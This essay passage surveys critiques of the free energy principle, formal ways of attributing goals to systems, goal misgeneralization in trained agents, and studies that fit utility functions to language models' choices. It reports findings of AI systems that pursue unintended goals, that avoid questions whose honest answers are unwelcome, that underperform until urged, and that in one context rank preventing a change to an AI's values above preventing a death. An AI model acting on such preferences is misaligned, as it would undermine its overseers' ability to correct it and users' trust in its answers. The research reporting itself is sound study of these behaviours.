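That paper was a reply to *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020), which checked the steps of a version that Friston published in 2013. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found that two definitions of the boundary were not equivalent. One forbids direct influence between inside and outside, while the other, the Markov blanket, requires internal and external states to be statistically independent once we know the blanket. In one of their counterexamples, with a single variable in each group, the internal and external variables never influence each other directly, but the density they give implies a correlation of 0.15 between the two when the blanket is held fixed.

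For example, suppose noise from a street affects the people in the houses on either side, who never meet. The street is the boundary between them, and its present state doesn't contain its whole history. Even knowing how loud the street is now, we should think someone in one house is more likely to be tired if someone in the other is, because both heard last night's noise.

Biehl and colleagues also proved that the central lemma of the 2013 version was false as stated. There need not be any belief that depends only on the internal states and makes the drift a descent on free energy. Even if there is one, it can be wrong by any amount, because the drift depends on the slope of F, and adding a constant to D doesn't change that slope. For example, suppose a thermometer always reads five degrees too high, and the true temperature and the thermometer's "belief" both have a spread of one degree.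 Then D is 12.5 at every temperature, and the slope of F is the same as for a perfect thermometer. Biehl and colleagues concluded that Friston had not justified interpreting the drift as inference.

Friston and colleagues wrote of these observations that "some are correct and none confound" the principle. They said that the principle applies only when both definitions of the boundary hold, which early versions had failed to make explicit. They also said that it rules out any circulation that links internal or active states to external or sensory ones. Circulation can remain between internal and active states, as in the rhythm of breathing, and between external and sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates. They replied that the size of the error in the belief doesn't matter if it is roughly constant, but acknowledged that nothing guarantees this. The published version of the reply (2021)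 also states the assumption that Γ and Q vary slowly enough to count as constant.

The reply repairs the mathematics by attributing the belief to the average internal state for a given blanket, instead of to the internal state itself, as in 2013. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different theory to which their technical objections don't apply, but they doubt that the belief still belongs to the organism's interior. The average internal state depends only on the blanket, so it can't contain any information about the outside that the blanket doesn't.

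### An average drift that predicts no movement

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how many systems meet the conditions. They studied some of the simplest candidates, in which each variable returns to rest on its own and the others pull on it weakly, in proportion to their values. Even among these, most systems have no exact Markov blanket, because a sensory or active state that affects both internal and external states leaves them slightly dependent on each other. The requirement of no circulation between the four groups is stricter still, because influences between groups must then be equally strong in both directions. An eye, for example, would have to affect the scene in front of it as much as the scene affects the eye.

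They also objected to the words "on average", because the average drift of a state can differ from the drift of the average state. An example of our own meets all the conditions. Put four variables in a row, in the order external, sensory, active and internal. Each returns to rest at rate 1, feels equal noise, and is pulled by its neighbours at a tenth of their value. For the external variable y and the sensory variable s, this means

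dy/dt = −y + 0.1s.

When s = 1, the most likely value of y is 0.1, and the average drift of y is −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. But s is returning to rest. If the active variable is at zero, s falls at an average rate of 0.99, and the most likely value of y falls with it, by about 0.1 per time unit. The average drift is zero only because y is, on average, at its most likely value for that s, and it can't be used to predict where y is going. In a system with circulation, Aguilera and colleagues found that the average drift even pointed away from a resting state that the system was spiralling into.

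Several supporters of the principle responded. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) discusses the ambiguity that Aguilera and colleagues had found in the equation for the most likely state, but argues that the critics misinterpreted surprisal and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) argues that Markov blankets may be common in spatially extended systems whose parts affect only their neighbours. If so, the principle covers more systems than the critics supposed. That would not answer the objection from the row of four variables, which has a Markov blanket and still moves differently from its average drift.

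The defenders' claims have become more modest as the mathematics has improved. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a mathematical thesis by a former collaborator of Friston's, describes the free energy principle as a physicist's intuition that had lacked rigorous foundations. The newer work is called Bayesian mechanics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. Neither principle is a falsifiable theory of how things behave, although someone can test whether a particular system fits the description. The principle of least action supplies what someone needs to simulate the throw of a ball, but not instructions for throwing it. Radomski and Dołęga dispute the comparison in *Forced Friends* (2024).

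### A rock that prefers to sit still

A principle that is almost a tautology may apply to things that nobody thinks have preferences. Forum discussions of optimization often use the example of a rock. If we say that the rock most prefers to stay where it is, or to roll when something bumps it, then it maximizes its utility perfectly. Treating log density as value has the same result, since the rock is nearly always where it prefers to be. A utility function rules out some behaviour only if we can check it against an independent scale, such as the money in a money pump. The rock never pays for anything, so nothing it does can contradict the preference we gave it.

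McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved how general the problem is. In their framework, a system receives an input and produces an output at each step, each from a finite set. Its *policy* gives the probability of each output after every possible history. From the policy, an observer can learn far more than from a histogram, including what the system would do in situations that never arise.

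To attribute a goal to a system, the observer imagines a world for it to act in. This *teleo-environment* takes the system's outputs, returns inputs, and at each step may register a success that the system can't observe. It represents what the system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to achieve. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once.

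Every policy is optimal in some teleo-environment. The easiest one to construct is one where the system succeeds at the first step whatever it does, so even a rock or a machine that tosses coins is optimal there. A stricter test is whether there is a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one, so that the goal and beliefs together specify the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy passes this test if and only if it is deterministic.

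A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is their weighted average, so it can never do better than the best of them. For example, a machine might go left or right with equal probability. If going left succeeds 60% of the time and going right 40%, the machine succeeds 50% of the time and would do better by always going left. If both succeed equally often, the machine is optimal, but so is one that always goes left.

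For any deterministic system, we can construct a goal from its behaviour that makes its policy the only optimal one. Suppose a lamp always copies the last position of a switch that someone flips at random. At each step, the lamp has a 50% chance of success, provided it has made no copying mistakes so far. A lamp that never makes a mistake is certain to succeed eventually, while one that might make a mistake has a lower chance, because the mistake could come before success does. The lamp's own policy is therefore the only optimal one.

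The theorem allows a deterministic system to have more than one goal. Many other teleo-environments may specify the same lamp, and they can differ in more than the zero and unit that von Neumann and Morgenstern left open. The theorem also allows random behaviour to reveal preferences. In the choice chains, the subject's inconsistency let the experimenter recover the sizes of the utilities, but only by assuming Luce's rule. McGregor and colleagues assume no rule for errors.

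Limits on memory can also make random behaviour uniquely optimal. A driver who must take the second exit, but can't remember whether they have passed the first, will fail if they always turn off or never do. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best they can do.

A permissible attribution can also give the system beliefs that don't match how often it is actually in each situation. In a case adapted from McGregor and colleagues, the system's first step succeeds nine times in ten and leads to room X. Otherwise it leads to room Y, which looks the same. Button A brings success in X, and button B brings success in Y. A second success adds nothing, so the best policy is always to press B, even though B does nothing in X, where the system usually is. An observer can describe the system as believing that it is in Y. Researchers using the free energy principle tend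 to look for a single belief that matches the system's typical surroundings.

### What the log density explains

The log density describes where a system is found, provided the system has a stationary density and a baseline. Using it to explain behaviour as well requires restrictions such as constant Q and a suitable boundary, which some systems don't meet. Someone must also decide which states count. Over a long enough period, a fish's most frequent state is being dead. Friston and Ao avoid this result by conditioning the density on there being a fish. That is reasonable, but it means the observer has already decided which outcomes would be failures.

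Even among the states of a living animal, frequency can be a misleading guide to preference. Friston and Ao give thirst as an example of a costly state and satiety as an attractive one. Suppose a desert animal is thirsty 95% of the time and sated the other 5%. If log density is read as utility, thirst is worth 2.9 units more than satiety. As with the users of the managed lake, circumstances keep the animal in a state that it would leave if it could. In the car example, Friston and Ao avoided this problem by assigning a cost to each position themselves. The simulated car reached the target, but its goal came from those costs, not from a record of where cars spend their time.

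The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended attributing goals in a different way. He described treating something as if it had beliefs and goals as a stance that an observer chooses to take. The test of the stance is whether it helps to predict what the system will do, so it doesn't matter that the observer could also take it towards a rock. McGregor and colleagues adopt this view, but acknowledge that they can't yet use their framework to distinguish useful attributions from useless ones. They would need something like a measure of how well an attributed goal predicts behaviour.

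For example, someone who assumes that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees can predict that it will turn on the heating when a window lets in cold air, without knowing how it is wired. They could not predict this by assuming only that the thermostat is trying to do exactly what it does, because they would first have to find out what it does.

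## Trained agents: measuring goals by how well they predict choices

Artificial agents allow a stricter test of an assumed goal than thermostats do. Researchers can train an agent with a known reward, change its surroundings and see whether the goal still predicts what it does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end.

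The trained agent reliably reached the coin. An agent trying to reach the end of the level would have visited the same places equally often and earned the same reward. The agent's positions and training loss therefore could not show which goal it had learned.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It still dodged the enemies, so it had kept its skills but no longer used them to get the reward, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin often lies in its path. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the agent got stuck or killed less often than the baseline.

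The end of the level is itself an ambiguous goal, since the agent might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. An observer who took the critic's estimates as the agent's utility function would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

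In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and was then put in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Nobody could have learned this from records of its training runs, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

More varied training can separate the goals before deployment. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze agent that had to find cheese needed more variety, and kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over a fairly large region.

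*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent to go to the cheese instead of the corner. If the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, an agent that always goes to the corner gets 99% of the possible reward, so training for the highest average reward hardly penalizes it. The paper proposes training the agent to reduce its worst shortfall from the best possible score, which for this agent occurs in the hundredth maze.

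### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Moving the coin can rule out one goal, but it doesn't measure how well another fits. Matt MacDermott, who gave the example of the ball and its three holes, later worked on such a measure. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's predictive test for attributing goals and defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Under this measure, a system's decisions are goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that assuming the system optimizes U predicts them.

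The prediction has to allow for systems that optimize imperfectly. For each average utility that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing else about the system. For a single decision, this gives the probability of action a in situation s as

π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(β·E[U|a,s]),

where E[U|a,s] is the average utility that follows from the action. This is Luce's rule again, with β for how decisive the system is. When there are several decisions in a row, the exponent also takes account of later ones. The measure is then

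MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/k))].

The sum covers all the decisions, k is the number of actions available at each, and E averages over the system's behavior. MEG is therefore the improvement in prediction over random guessing, at the best-fitting β.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or right with equal probability. It can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

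0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

We can use the same corridor to compare MEG with the logarithm of long-run frequencies. Suppose one mouse always goes to the cheese, another always turns right, and each repeats the task many times.

| Position of the cheese | Cheese-seeker: runs ending on the right | Right-turner: runs ending on the right | Cheese-seeker: MEG towards cheese | Right-turner: MEG towards cheese |
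|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left or right at random | 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always left | 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The frequencies depend only on where each mouse ends up. When the cheese moves at random, the cheese-seeker's utility comes out the same for both ends, although it always reaches the cheese. Recording the cheese's position as well would correct this, but the observer would first have to know that cheese mattered. MEG also uses what the mouse sees and what each action would lead to. In the second row, it correctly attributes no goal of reaching cheese to the right-turner.

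In the first row, however, MEG doesn't distinguish the mice either because, like the CoinRun agent in training, they behave identically until someone moves the reward. The last row shows a different problem. The right-turner scores 0.69 because a negative β, which treats it as avoiding the cheese, predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the score a minus sign in such cases.

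### What MacDermott and colleagues proved and found

Adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number doesn't change MEG. Without the search over β, doubling the utilities would make the cheese-seeker look more goal-directed, because the predictions would become more confident. MEG avoids this problem, which also arose with the ball on the track, by measuring only how well a utility function fits. MEG is zero for a system that acts at random, and for any utility function whose value the system can't affect.

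Another result is that if a system can influence an outcome only through some earlier state, it is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. Observers can therefore detect that an agent is trying to bring about something next week from how it affects tomorrow's state, without waiting for the outcome. But a state with a high score may be a means instead of an end.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal at the far end. They computed the best policy for each of four goal-region lengths, then scored each policy against the actual reward and against the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find.

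| Length of goal region | MEG towards the actual reward | MEG towards the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The search doesn't always find the best function, so in the first row the function it found did worse than the actual reward. In the other rows the function it found did much better, although each policy was optimal for the actual reward. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves more precisely. This function is close to a record of where the agent spends its time. An observer could test the function by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent went to the other goal squares.

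MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that computing MEG may be impractical for large systems, and that the observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment. The score also depends on which variables the observer considers. Any deterministic system has the maximum score towards its own actions, the same problem that arose with the rock, so they let the observer score only goals over other variables. A language model's own text would therefore be a poor choice of target. Leaving out the variable that the system's goal actually concerns can make the score misleadingly low. They also say that MEG measures behaviour only in the situations that occur, and suggest that extending it to deliberate changes in the environment might separate true goals from ones that coincide with them.

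The theory of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, explains what such changes can achieve. Langosco and colleagues cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first is the scale of the reward, which no experiment can detect because rescaling doesn't change behaviour. The second arises when two rewards agree in every situation so far but disagree in a new one. An experimenter who can create that situation can tell them apart. In principle, enough experiments identify the goal of a perfect optimizer that sees everything and behaves consistently in new environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026).

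### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

An agent may visit a state only because it could reach no other, but when researchers offer it a choice, they know which alternative it passed up. The desert animal that is thirsty 95% of the time will still drink if someone offers it water. Researchers can also offer choices between outcomes that never compete in ordinary life, such as the yellow gem and the red line, and choices that include gambles.

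Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put such choices to 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked the models which of two they preferred. They repeated each question with the options in both orders. To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², so that a model chooses x over y with probability

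P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, for example, the model chooses x 84% of the time. This is close to Luce's rule, but the errors have a different distribution.

A single set of utilities predicted choices better for more capable models than for less capable ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a loop (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with 25% for random choices. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes in more capable models, which supports treating these utilities as cardinal. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

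Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of different numbers of lives and calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model's answers to direct questions may contradict this preference.

### Framing and stability

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Training may have taught the model to answer such questions neutrally, so this doesn't prove that the forced choices were meaningless. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that the options were equal or that it depended, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

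The order of the options matters most when the preference is weak. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how often the position of a gamble in the question decided the choice. The rate was 0% when one gamble was better in every respect, 14% when higher returns came with higher risk, and 42% when the fitted utilities were equal. This is consistent with a small position bias that changes the choice only when the options are otherwise close. Asking in both orders cancels the bias, but a forced choice can still make near-indifference look like a ranking.

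Changing the task that surrounds a question has larger effects. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, which answered questions either on their own or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest.

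Part of this variation comes from using ratios. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, so a small shift in the utility of an outcome worth almost nothing can change the ratio enormously. Using ratios doesn't explain the changes in rank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none when it answered the bare question. The bare question was also one of the more unusual contexts, so researchers can't treat it as a neutral baseline.

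One response is to fit more than one utility function. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict models' pairwise choices better than a single one. This could be because a model's ranking depends on context. But several rankings will usually fit the data better than one because they are more flexible, so the test has to use choices left out of the fitting.

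### From choices to other behaviour

Even a stable ranking may predict only more choices of the same kind. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks as a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Judges who didn't know about the prize compared work done for outcomes the model ranked high with work done for outcomes it ranked low.

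Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a plea for effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models were capable of better work. They may not have believed the prize was real, but prizes had some effect, since harmful ones made the work worse. A utility function that describes a model's choices therefore doesn't necessarily describe which outcomes it will work harder for.

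Other researchers have given the choices consequences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that utilities estimated from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models begin or complete whichever task they chose. More capable models again had fewer loops in their preferences. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. A log of completed tasks would not show these preferences, because users normally decide what a model works on.

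Measures of goal-directedness for language models usually start from a goal that someone has assigned. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. Their score is

(actual result − random result)/(result with full use of abilities − random result).

They estimated a model's abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is then 0.75. Most of the models they tested, all from early 2025 or earlier, scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements than when measuring was their only task. The score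 measures how fully a model pursues an assigned goal, but it can't be used to identify a different goal that the model pursues instead.

Arghal and colleagues also changed the environment and looked inside the network. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. But when they added a key to a grid with no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that behaved similarly. They rewarded it for opening chests in an environment where keys were scarce, and it kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use.

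Wasted moves can also come from a mistaken belief. A model that has the goal's position wrong by one square will seem to miss the goal on purpose. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid and found that the model's moves broadly agreed with it. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that errors in an agent's picture of the world limit what anyone can infer about its goals from behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises related doubts, which Arghal and colleagues summarize as problems with vague goals, uncertainty and settings with several agents.

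### What long runs could add

An observer who measures MEG or offers choices has to decide in advance which outcomes to consider. Long unsupervised runs can reveal outcomes that nobody thought to ask about, as the conversations between copies of Claude did. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods. They let models write freely, then created questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model preferred these questions to ones people had asked on Quora. This suggests that what a model produces when left alone can indicate what it will choose. But there were only 20 such questions, and a language model wrote them, which may have contributed to the preference because the models also preferred well-written questions.

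Long runs can also expose tendencies too weak to show up in a short test. In the earlier example of a conversation that drifts slowly up through 51 levels, an observer testing single messages would need about 2,500 of them to reliably tell the drift from an even chance. A single conversation would climb from the bottom to near the top in roughly 1,250 messages, and the observer wouldn't need to know in advance which levels to look for. Wang and colleagues' free sessions with software tools stopped after ten turns, too early for such a drift to build up.

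A shared endpoint would then be a candidate goal, which researchers could test as Langosco and colleagues tested the coin. Suppose agents left to maintain websites for a month usually end up with thousands of backup copies. Researchers could supply reliable backups from elsewhere and see whether the agents stop making their own. If they stop, they were probably trying to protect the data. If they continue, the copies may just come from an instruction that repeats every hour.
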